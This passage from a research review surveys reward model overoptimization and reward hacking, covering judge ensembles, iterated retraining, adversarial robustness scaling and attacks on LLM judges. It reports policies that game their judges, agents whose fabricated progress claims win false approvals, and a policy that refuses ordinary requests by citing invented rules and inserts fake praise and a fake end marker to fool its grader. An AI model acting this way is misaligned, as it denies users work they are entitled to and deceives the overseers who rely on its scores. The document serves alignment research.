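Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for exploits that ensembles did not stop. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% for policies trained against three of the five individual judges and for those trained against the ensemble. On the summarization task, policies doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the original posts. Where the judges scored factual consistency, policies learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left less room for factual errors.

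The reward models in these ensembles already came from different pretraining runs, but they had all learned from the same comparisons. In the summarization data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, but much shorter than those the policies ended up writing. All five reward models kept rewarding length beyond the range of the data, which is an example of extremal Goodhart, and averaging their scores did not remove the error because they all shared it.

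Judges from a single pretraining run have even more in common, because they start fine-tuning with the same internal representation of text and differ only in the last stage of training. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) further reduced the computation an ensemble needs by attaching three output heads to a single 1.3-billion-parameter model. This design reduced overoptimization, as measured against a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. But an error in the part of the model the heads share can still affect all three scores.

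Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much correlated errors limit an ensemble. Suppose that J judges have errors with the same variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the ensemble's average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

An ensemble of J judges is therefore only as good as this number of independent ones:

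J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent judges and 100 judges to 1.98, with an upper limit of 2 however many are added.

They also derived a limit on how much best-of-n can exploit the error that remains. If the errors have light tails and the judges have no constant bias on the prompt, the ensemble overstates the quality of the response it selects from K candidates by at most, on average,

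√(2v · log K)

where v is the variance of the ensemble's error when the errors are normally distributed. For σ² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 100 candidates, the limit is 3.0 for one judge, 2.35 for five judges and 2.15 for an unlimited number. With 10,000 candidates, the limit for five judges rises to 3.3. More judges lower the limit at first, but more sampling keeps raising it.

Lowering a score when judges disagree gives no protection against an error that all the judges make equally. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. The scores alone therefore cannot distinguish good work from an error common to every judge.

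A developer therefore needs an outside reference, but Afrin and Shihab showed that noise in that reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. They proposed using two references with independent errors, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge. The covariance between the judges' errors measured against one reference and those measured against the other then excludes the references' own noise.

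### Retraining over several rounds

As the policy changes, an ensemble of fixed judges still has to score text unlike its training data. Retraining the judge on the policy's latest responses addresses this problem directly, and Gao and colleagues' formula had predicted gains from it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested retraining in simulation, with a 410-million-parameter policy, judges of 70 million or 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new judge and optimized a policy against it.

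The gains shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was much smaller. Most of this improvement came by the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth under every method. The formula also predicts diminishing gains, since its term β log k grows by 0.69β between rounds one and two but by only 0.29β between rounds three and four.

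The researchers compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores as well as their averages. In every round, the two distributions first became more alike as the policy approached the responses in the new judge's training data, then diverged again at high KL. Each new judge was reliable on a wider range of responses than the last, but the policy could still move outside that range.

Training each judge on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a mixed sample of constant size. By the fourth round, the pooled data contained four times as many comparisons, so part of the benefit came from having more data. The 160-million-parameter judges consistently did better than the 70-million-parameter ones. The difference was largest for ensembles of judges from successive rounds, and at the larger size these ensembles came close to the results of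 pooling the data.

Improving the judge did not reliably repair a policy that had already overoptimized. The safest approach was to restart from the original policy in every round. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. Prolonged optimization had made the policy's responses less varied, which left the new judge fewer alternatives to reward. Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement overall, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely did not recover.

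The simulation also gave retraining an advantage that it may lack in practice, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and judges that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots. If human labelers miss the same flaw as the judge, new comparisons will not correct the flaw.

### When a small average error is not enough

Theorems by Kwa and colleagues on light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors show why a small average error does not make a judge safe to optimize against. In their setup, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is true quality, X is the judge's error, and both average zero under the starting policy. The error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

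Suppose, for illustration, that an error greater than x occurs with probability 1/x³. The starting policy then writes a response with an error above 1,000 once in a billion tries. Now change the policy so that it writes such responses once in a thousand tries, keeping the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. The average proxy reward rises by at least 1, because one response in a thousand earns an extra 1,000 or more. The KL divergence is approximately

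0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.000000001) ≈ 0.014 nats

The exact value is 0.013, because the other responses become slightly less likely. If the threshold is raised to 100,000 and the policy exceeds it once in 10,000 tries, the average proxy reward rises by at least 10 and the KL divergence drops to 0.0024 nats. At still higher thresholds, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero.

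Kwa and colleagues proved that if true quality has a light tail, a policy whose KL divergence from the starting policy is close to zero must have almost the same average quality as the starting policy. A KL penalty does not stop such a policy from exploiting the reward model, because the policy has hardly moved by that measure.

The same strategy is inefficient when errors are light-tailed. If the error follows a standard normal distribution, the starting policy exceeds an error of 10 about once in 10²³ tries. Raising that to one in ten would increase the average proxy reward by about 1 but require a KL divergence of about 5 nats from the starting policy. Shifting the whole error distribution up by 1 gives the same increase with only 0.5 nats. The most efficient policy therefore makes moderately high-scoring responses more common, and these tend to have higher true quality as well as higher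 errors. This is why true quality can keep rising under light-tailed errors, provided that the errors are independent of quality and quality has no upper bound.

Whether a judge with a small average error resists overoptimization depends on how that error is distributed. In the heavy-tailed example, errors above 1,000 add only about 0.0000015 to the judge's average error, and a test set of 10,000 responses would have about one chance in 100,000 of containing one. A larger judge could have lower average error and higher static accuracy but still have a tail like this.

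The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues used an adversarial search method to look for extreme scores in Starling 7B, an open reward model. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the original model would exceed 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible text. A judge with a bounded scale, such as 0 to 9, cannot give unlimited rewards, but a policy can still exploit responses that wrongly receive a 9.

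An imperfect judge can also cause a downturn without making extreme errors. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes a simple statistical model in which a judge helps choose among k sampled answers. When the judge's target differs from the correct answer, the best number of samples can be finite. Suppose a policy's numerical answers scatter around 0, the correct value is 2, and the judge gives its highest score to 3. As k increases, the selected answer moves from 0 toward 3 and is most accurate partway. If the judge's target were 2.1, extra sampling would do much less harm, because the selected answer would settle only 0.1 from the correct value.

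Halder and Pehlevan found the same qualitative pattern when Mistral 7B judged Llama 3 8B's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. In this analysis, a better judge reduces the damage from excessive sampling, but more samples are guaranteed to help only if the judge's target is correct.

### What accuracy predicts

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared the effects of size and accuracy in methods that train a policy directly on preferences. The 1-billion-parameter policies began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter policies were less prone to it and showed little or no overoptimization with one of the three training methods. In these methods the policy also acts as its own implicit reward model, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a larger judge from that of a larger policy. Among policies of the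 same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward model had no discernible relationship with response quality.

Studies of separate reward models found a somewhat closer connection between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported a weak positive correlation between the two. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies, and how well accuracy predicted policy performance depended on how it was measured. Experiments in 2026 reported that higher static accuracy could accompany worse training results.

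Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that existing benchmarks for reward models correlated only weakly with the performance of optimized policies, and they identified three improvements. First, the preferred and rejected responses should differ as little as possible except in correctness. If the correct response is usually longer, for example, a judge can pass the test by rewarding length. Second, a test should compare many good and bad responses for each prompt, because a single pair might miss the error that a policy will exploit. Third, the responses should come from a variety of models, because a judge in use will encounter many styles of writing.

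Kim and colleagues warned against designing a benchmark only to predict overoptimization. Benchmarks that correlated extremely well with the degree of overoptimization had a weaker correlation with performance on some downstream tasks.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores, which affects how quickly a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) derived a lower bound on how fast training raises the probability of a response y. The main term in favor of y is proportional to

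π(y)² · (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, r(y) is the judge's score, and V is the average score of the policy's responses. The rest of the bound subtracts a similar quantity, summed over all responses, and a term for the KL penalty.

Two judges can rank every response in the same order, and so have identical accuracy, but train a policy at very different speeds. Suppose one judge's scores for the policy's usual responses span a full point, while the other's span only a hundredth of a point, with the rest of its range used for text the policy hardly ever writes. Without a KL penalty, the second judge would at first change the policy only about a hundredth as fast. After a fixed number of steps, it might appear to resist overoptimization only because the policy had changed very little. The squared probability also means that scores on common responses matter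 far more than scores on rare ones, so the most effective judge for one policy may not be the most effective for another.

### Judging newer models

A judge's accuracy also depends on which models wrote the responses. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on responses from older, weaker models and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones. In one of its two datasets, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older models answered 17% to 26% of questions correctly and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, so the right verdict did not depend on taste.

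The researchers trained three judges, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, using three training methods for each. On the mathematics problems, all nine combinations, including those with the largest judge, were less accurate on the newer models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of this loss could have occurred because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. To measure the benefit of better training data, the researchers retrained the judges on responses from the newer models, which improved accuracy on those responses by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

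No policy in this study had trained against the judges, so the losses came only from ordinary differences between generations of models. The updated judges lost little on older responses, ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on those responses. Singh and colleagues found that training a judge on the older responses first and then on the newer ones gave a better balance between the two than training on either set alone.

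## 2024 to 2026: whether larger models withstand deliberate attacks

The judges in Singh and colleagues' study lost accuracy even though nobody was trying to fool them. Research on adversarial robustness measures how often a model fails on inputs chosen to make it fail. Training a policy against a judge has a similar effect, because it makes responses the judge overrates more common, whether or not anyone intends this. A model's resistance to attack is therefore some guide to how reliable it would be as a judge during such training.

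Attack tests are an imperfect guide to how a judge holds up in training, partly because they are harsher in some ways. Many attacks use the target model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and they often produce gibberish. A policy usually receives only a score. It also starts from ordinary text, and reaching gibberish from there takes a large KL divergence, as Kwa and colleagues found with Starling 7B. Attack tests can also be too mild, because an attack often targets one input at a time with a fixed budget, while a training run queries the judge continually and carries over what works from one prompt to the next. Tests that use gibberish also don't measure whether a judge overrates fluent responses that are too long or too confident.

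### Size without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) was the first large public study of size and robustness in language models. The researchers tested Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer and fine-tuning it on 20,000 examples, much as developers build a reward model.

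Two of the six classification tasks were ordinary ones, detecting spam and deciding whether an IMDB film review was positive. In two others, models judged which of two conversations from Bai and colleagues' human preference data was more helpful, or more harmless. In the last two, they judged whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer. In a seventh task, which required writing, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests.

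Each of the three attacks added a short string to the input. One chose the string at random, one used the model's gradients to choose it, and one searched for an effective string without gradients. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a larger model's higher accuracy would not be mistaken for greater robustness.

Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word length. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size gave some protection on film reviews and harmlessness, none on spam, and no clear benefit on helpfulness.

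The two preference tasks are the closest to a reward model's work, and no model reached 75% accuracy on either, even without an attack. The researchers varied the strength of the attacks to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. They gave the gradient attack only two steps on the preference tasks, compared with ten on spam and film reviews, so the preference classifiers seem to have been easier to fool.

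In the refusal task, each larger Qwen2.5 model was more robust than the last. However, these chat models had already gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues attributed the trend to larger models learning more from it.

Attackers benefited from scale more consistently than defenders did. Attack success rose smoothly with the compute that the attacker spent, for every model family, size and attack. The researchers summarized these curves with straight lines relating the logarithm of the odds of success to the logarithm of compute. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the attacker's compute, such a line means

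ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a

Here a is the slope of the line and b sets its height. If a = 0.5 and an attack succeeds 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), a hundred times as much compute multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the success rate to 53%. Another factor of a hundred raises it to 92%. A model that withstands an attack of one strength in a test may therefore fail against a stronger one.

To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues expressed attack compute as a fraction of each model's pretraining compute. By this measure, larger models were usually harder to attack, and extra compute often helped the attacker less against them. This pattern generally held for Pythia on both preference tasks. One exception was the gradient-free attack on spam, where extra compute helped the attacker more against larger models.

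### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the correct labels, and repeat. This resembles retraining a judge on the policy's latest responses. In each round, Howe and colleagues generated 200 new attacked examples and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the attacked and the original data. They trained all the Pythia sizes this way, as well as Qwen2.5 models up to 7 billion parameters.

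On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each round used more. Large models that started with an advantage kept it, but the training did not widen it.

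This trade-off may suit judges. When people have to label the examples a policy has exploited, labels can be scarcer than compute, so a larger judge that learns from fewer labels could be worth the extra compute. The experiment only partly supports this, because its attacked examples kept their original labels and needed no new human ones.

A defence is also more useful if it works against attacks the model didn't train on. Models of all sizes that had trained against the gradient attack also resisted the weaker gradient-free one. Training against random strings protected smaller models from the gradient attack more than it protected larger ones. But when the attack string moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the string was at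 the beginning.

The last result suggests that repairing a judge one exploit at a time may not be enough. Larger models applied what they had learned to a somewhat different attack, but even the largest had limits, and a policy can still exploit whatever kind of error remains.

### The balance between attack and defence

Howe and colleagues then combined the two sides. For each model, they estimated how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time, and how this changed as the defender spent more on adversarial training. With both amounts on logarithmic scales, a straight line of slope s means

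attack compute needed = c × (defence compute)^s

where c sets the height of the line. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute doubles what the attacker needs. The slope was below 1 at every size tested.

If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute for adversarial training would only double the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. An attacker who also used four times as much compute would then have twice what it needs, so more than 2% of its attacks would succeed. A slope below 1 therefore favors attackers when both sides increase their compute by the same factor.

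That comparison holds model size fixed. The lines for larger models lay higher and further to the left, so the same amount of defence compute forced the attacker to use more compute. Suppose the defender uses four times as much compute and also switches to a larger model whose line is three times as high. The extra defence doubles the compute the attacker needs and the larger model triples it, so the attacker needs 2 × 3 = 6 times as much, compared with the defender's fourfold increase. Howe and colleagues concluded that if the trend continues, sufficiently large models with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

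This conclusion extrapolates from models of at most 11.6 billion parameters on a few classification tasks. The slope was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The compute needed for an attack matters less when the attacker is a policy in training. All three attacks have to run the target model, so a larger model takes more compute to attack partly because each attempt takes more. That might deter a criminal, but in a training run the developer pays for every query to the judge, so the added expense does not deter the policy from exploiting it. The number of attempts is the more relevant measure. Larger Pythia models withstood more steps of an attack than smaller ones, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes withstood similar numbers of steps.

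### More reasoning before the answer

A model can also use more compute by reasoning for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, withstand attacks. They varied the amount of reasoning and did no adversarial training against the attacks in the study.

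Many of the tasks had one clearly correct outcome. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. As the model reasoned more, attack success fell toward zero on most of these tasks. In some cases it first rose, probably because a model that reasons very little cannot follow the pattern the attacker wants. More reasoning also helped when attackers could directly optimize the model's internal representation of the input, but the model struggled most when its task was difficult and the attacker's goal was simple.

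Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between took 15.6 to 16.8. When the researchers tried the successful prompts at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and about 20% at each of the top three.

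More reasoning did not help when another model repeatedly rephrased requests for potentially harmful information. At every level of reasoning, a request got through within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguous rules rather than a failure of robustness, because many of the rephrased requests had legitimate uses and answering them did not clearly break any rule. They compared the model to a court, which can apply a clear law more reliably with more time to think but still faces loopholes in an unclear one. Judges that grade answers against a known solution have fairly clear rules to apply, while judges of helpfulness or good writing usually don't.

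Reasoning also creates new weaknesses. Some attacks made the models reason less, which was effective against o1-mini but less so against the more capable o1-preview. At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models such as Qwen3 more robust. But when attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. That is an argument for giving a policy the judge's score but not its reasoning.

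*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reported that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance because it has trained on attacked data. Model size did not explain the differences. On this account, reasoning can supplement adversarial training but not replace it.

### Reward models and hacked responses

Howe's classifiers and OpenAI's reasoning models were stand-ins for judges, but in *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested actual reward models. They assembled 1,203 pairs of responses, each containing a good response and a "hacked" one with a deliberate flaw, such as unsupported authority, a missing step in the reasoning, or flattery of the user. About two thirds of the pairs came from law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers wrote or revised the good responses, and GPT-5-mini added the flaws while keeping the length and structure. The hacked versions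 were on average only 1% longer, so a judge could not pass or fail by preferring longer or shorter responses.

The table gives results on the 967 pairs reserved for testing. Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows each model's result on the worst of 13 kinds of flaw.

| Reward model | Parameters | Preferred the good response | Worst kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% |
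| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% |

The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, came third, behind a 3-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model from another family. Compared with each of them, it did better on six kinds of flaw, worse on five and the same on two, although *HARVE* states that it did worse than both on most kinds. Its average was lower mainly because it often preferred responses that answered a slightly different question.

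Comparing models from different families is a poor test of size, because their developers also used different data and training methods. The two InternLM2 models allow a closer comparison, and the larger one scored 10 points higher. But it scored lower on responses that relied on fake or unsupported authority, at 83.8% compared with 89.9% for the smaller model. A policy trained against the larger model would have fewer kinds of flaw to exploit, but it might exploit this one more easily.

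Liu, Bo and colleagues edited the final set of weights that a reward model uses to compute its score, removing the part most closely associated with the flaws that had fooled the model. This small edit raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's average result across all the test pairs to 79.7%, almost the same as the unedited 20-billion-parameter model's. The edit drew on examples of the same flaws from the same benchmark, so it might do less against a flaw that a policy discovers for itself. The test pairs were also fixed in advance, so the results on them show which errors a judge makes, but not whether a policy would find them.

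### Judges that reason

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with and without written reasoning. On the difficult conversations in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, reasoning raised the largest judge's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8%. The smallest judge improved only from 44.5% to 46.6%, which is still worse than guessing. With reasoning, the smallest judge did gain about 19 points on both ordinary conversations and reasoning problems.

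The researchers tested the 4-billion-parameter judge for bias by changing irrelevant details, such as the order of the responses or a remark about which one most people preferred. Averaged over six kinds of change, the judge kept its verdict about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without. With or without reasoning, it was least consistent when the worse response was made longer, keeping its verdict 83.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.9% without. Reasoning used roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as much compute.

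On safety questions, a detailed rubric was a better use of that compute than reasoning. The same judge reached 95.3% accuracy with the rubric and 87.7% with reasoning. This agrees with Zaremba and colleagues' finding that clear rules matter. However, Jayarao and colleagues applied the same fixed changes to every judge and did not search for the changes that worked best against each one.

### Whether some weaknesses grow with capability

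In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) wrote that judges become less robust as they become more capable. The claim rests on one of those studies, whose results are more complicated.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that decide whether a response is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. The study began after a training run collapsed, with the policy no longer solving problems and writing only a few introductory words, which its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting as correct. The researchers then gave various judges ten nearly empty responses, such as a lone punctuation mark, on questions from five benchmarks and measured how often each judge accepted them.

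Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of these responses on average, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted only 12.6%. The larger model was nonetheless more accurate on an ordinary test of such judges, at 94.3% compared with 89.1%. Across the full range of sizes, the error rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion, so resistance did not consistently decline with size. The smallest model's low error rate is weak evidence of resistance, because its verdicts agreed with people's only slightly more than chance would predict.

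Other families do not show a clear inverse relationship either. Llama 3 accepted 80.6% of the empty responses at 70 billion parameters and 76.9% at 8 billion, although the larger model did better on one of the five benchmarks. The proprietary models, which were among the most capable in the test, had much lower averages: 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.0% for o1. Their worst results were still serious. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted one of the empty responses on 57.7% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark.

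Al Masoud and colleagues' explanation is that larger judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the response. Zhao and colleagues offered only a preliminary hypothesis and left the mechanism for later work, but one of their experiments fits Al Masoud and colleagues' explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, the 72-billion-parameter judge's error rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero.

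Written reasoning was an unreliable defence here. Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason first, then took a majority vote over five verdicts. This lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. These were general-purpose models prompted to reason, whereas o1 and Qwen3 were trained to reason.

For this weakness, training data mattered much more than model size. An earlier team had fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 graded responses, and the resulting verifier accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences with no solution, labeled as incorrect, which reduced the rate to 0.1%. A 32-billion-parameter model with the same training accepted 0.8%.

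Persuasive language may be a better example of a weakness that grows with capability. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 judges on responses that contained rhetorical appeals. Very small models were highly susceptible, but Llama 3.1 70B was easier to sway than the 8-billion-parameter version, and GPT-4o was easier to sway than GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggested that stronger models may respond more to persuasion because they understand it better. Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a trend, but the mechanism would matter for overoptimization because a policy can learn to write persuasively.

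Proprietary models resisted planted instructions, which tell the judge what verdict to give, better than open models did. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reported average attack success rates of 50.6% to 68.1% against open judges and 27.0% to 44.3% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer proprietary models had already overtaken. Committees of five to seven different models reduced the rate to between 10.2% and 26.8%. As with ensembles of reward models, the benefit depends on the members making different mistakes. Al Masoud and colleagues describe attacks developed on Llama 3 8B that also succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4, so judges of very different sizes can share a weakness.

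Tests of newer proprietary judges have compared individual models, not a range of sizes. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested judges that can read an AI agent's account of its reasoning when deciding whether the agent has completed a task. When the researchers rewrote those accounts without changing what the agent had done, every judge approved more failed attempts. Fabricated claims of progress raised GPT-4o's rate of false approvals by 20 to 30 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose by 7.8 points under another kind of rewriting, from about 16% to 23%, and that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, rose by 7.5 points, from about 6% to 14%. The newer judges were harder to mislead than GPT-4o, but o4-mini's rate of false approvals still more than doubled. Most of the judges had been similarly accurate before the rewriting, so their accuracy was a poor predictor of which would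 be misled most.

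## March 2026: training policies against larger and reasoning judges

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale published an experiment in which they trained policies against judges, rather than only testing the judges on prepared attacks. The judges varied in size and in whether they wrote out their reasoning, and a much larger judge scored the results. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the decline in quality. Judges that reasoned seemed to prevent it, but reading the policies' outputs gave the researchers reason to doubt this.

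### The experiment

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because anyone can read its reasoning, so smaller judges could learn from the reasoning as well as the verdicts. It scored each response from 0 to 9. Its instructions put most weight on doing what the user asked, followed by qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers also told it to treat attempts to manipulate the score as very poor responses, because policies had made such attempts in preliminary runs.

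The gold judge's scores yielded about 164,000 training examples, drawn from a broad mix of user requests, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on them. The judges without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion, because larger ones would have cost too much to run. They first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning along with its scores, a method called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which predicting a score of ŝ when the gold score was s earned a reward of

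1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

A prediction off by one point earned 0.99, one off by three earned 0.89, and an invalid answer earned −1. The second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their answers properly, which cut the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The starting policies were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each trained for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 requests that the judges had not seen, with no KL penalty in the main runs. Both the training judge and the gold judge then scored the policies on 1,000 held-out requests. The reasoning judges needed 32 GPUs, as many as the policies.

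Before any policy training, the researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning from 41.7 to 87.8, slightly above the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (85.9) and below the 8-billion-parameter one (89.3).

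### Larger judges without reasoning

Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022. The new result extends that trend to judges that answer in text, to newer models and to sizes above 3 billion parameters.

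Larger judges therefore delayed the turning point and raised the peak, which are two of the four meanings of resistance. The downturn still occurred, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was still wide by the end of training. The training judge's score also couldn't be used to decide when to stop near the peak, because it was still rising or already at its maximum.

The delay is harder to interpret than the higher peak, because Liu and colleagues measured optimization in training steps, and larger judges may have changed the policy more slowly. The largest judge was also only eight times the size of the smallest, compared with 1,000 times in Gao and colleagues' work. This eightfold increase did not come close to eliminating the downturn within 1,200 steps.

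A KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking either. The researchers trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and saw similar hacking at every weight. Gao and colleagues had also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score.

### Judges that reason

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores rose fairly slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and did not turn down. By the end, the policies earned nearly the maximum scores from their training judges and very high scores from the gold judge.

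Read without the responses themselves, these results would look like success on all four meanings of resistance.

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them followed the same pattern. The model refused an ordinary request, cited a usage policy as forbidding the task, and made up a rule to fit the request. It added an assessment that praised the refusal as correct. It also inserted text suggesting that the response had already ended, so that the praise might look like somebody else's comment.

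In one case, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about which personal habits to change to become successful. The policy declined to write it, citing an invented rule. The gold judge gave the refusal a 9. Its written reasoning treated the rule as real, described refusing as the right response and identified nothing manipulative.

The gold judge's instructions already contained a warning about manipulation and markers showing where the response began and ended. The researchers changed the wording, structure and format of those instructions and added rules aimed at this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-120b to resist planted instructions and to prioritize some sources of instructions over others, so the judge had at least some preparation.

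Gao and colleagues had warned about this kind of manipulation, but the policy that did it was not especially capable. The gold judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, although it uses only some of them for each token. A policy can learn such a trick through reinforcement learning without understanding the judge or planning to deceive it.

Two other results limit how far the finding extends. The Qwen policies performed worse than the Llama policy, which Liu and colleagues attributed to differences between the starting models. Reasoning also gave less protection at the smallest judge size, 1.7 billion parameters. Gold scores peaked higher and then fell less in training against the reasoning judge than against the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but they still fell.

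The cause of the slow rise before step 700 is less clear. It might reflect real improvement, with manipulation becoming dominant only later, in which case a developer who stopped early would have gained something from the reasoning judge. The published example of the refusal trick comes from step 1,100, and the experiment included no human ratings at earlier stages that could show whether the policy had improved.

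### Fooling a judge from outside the training run

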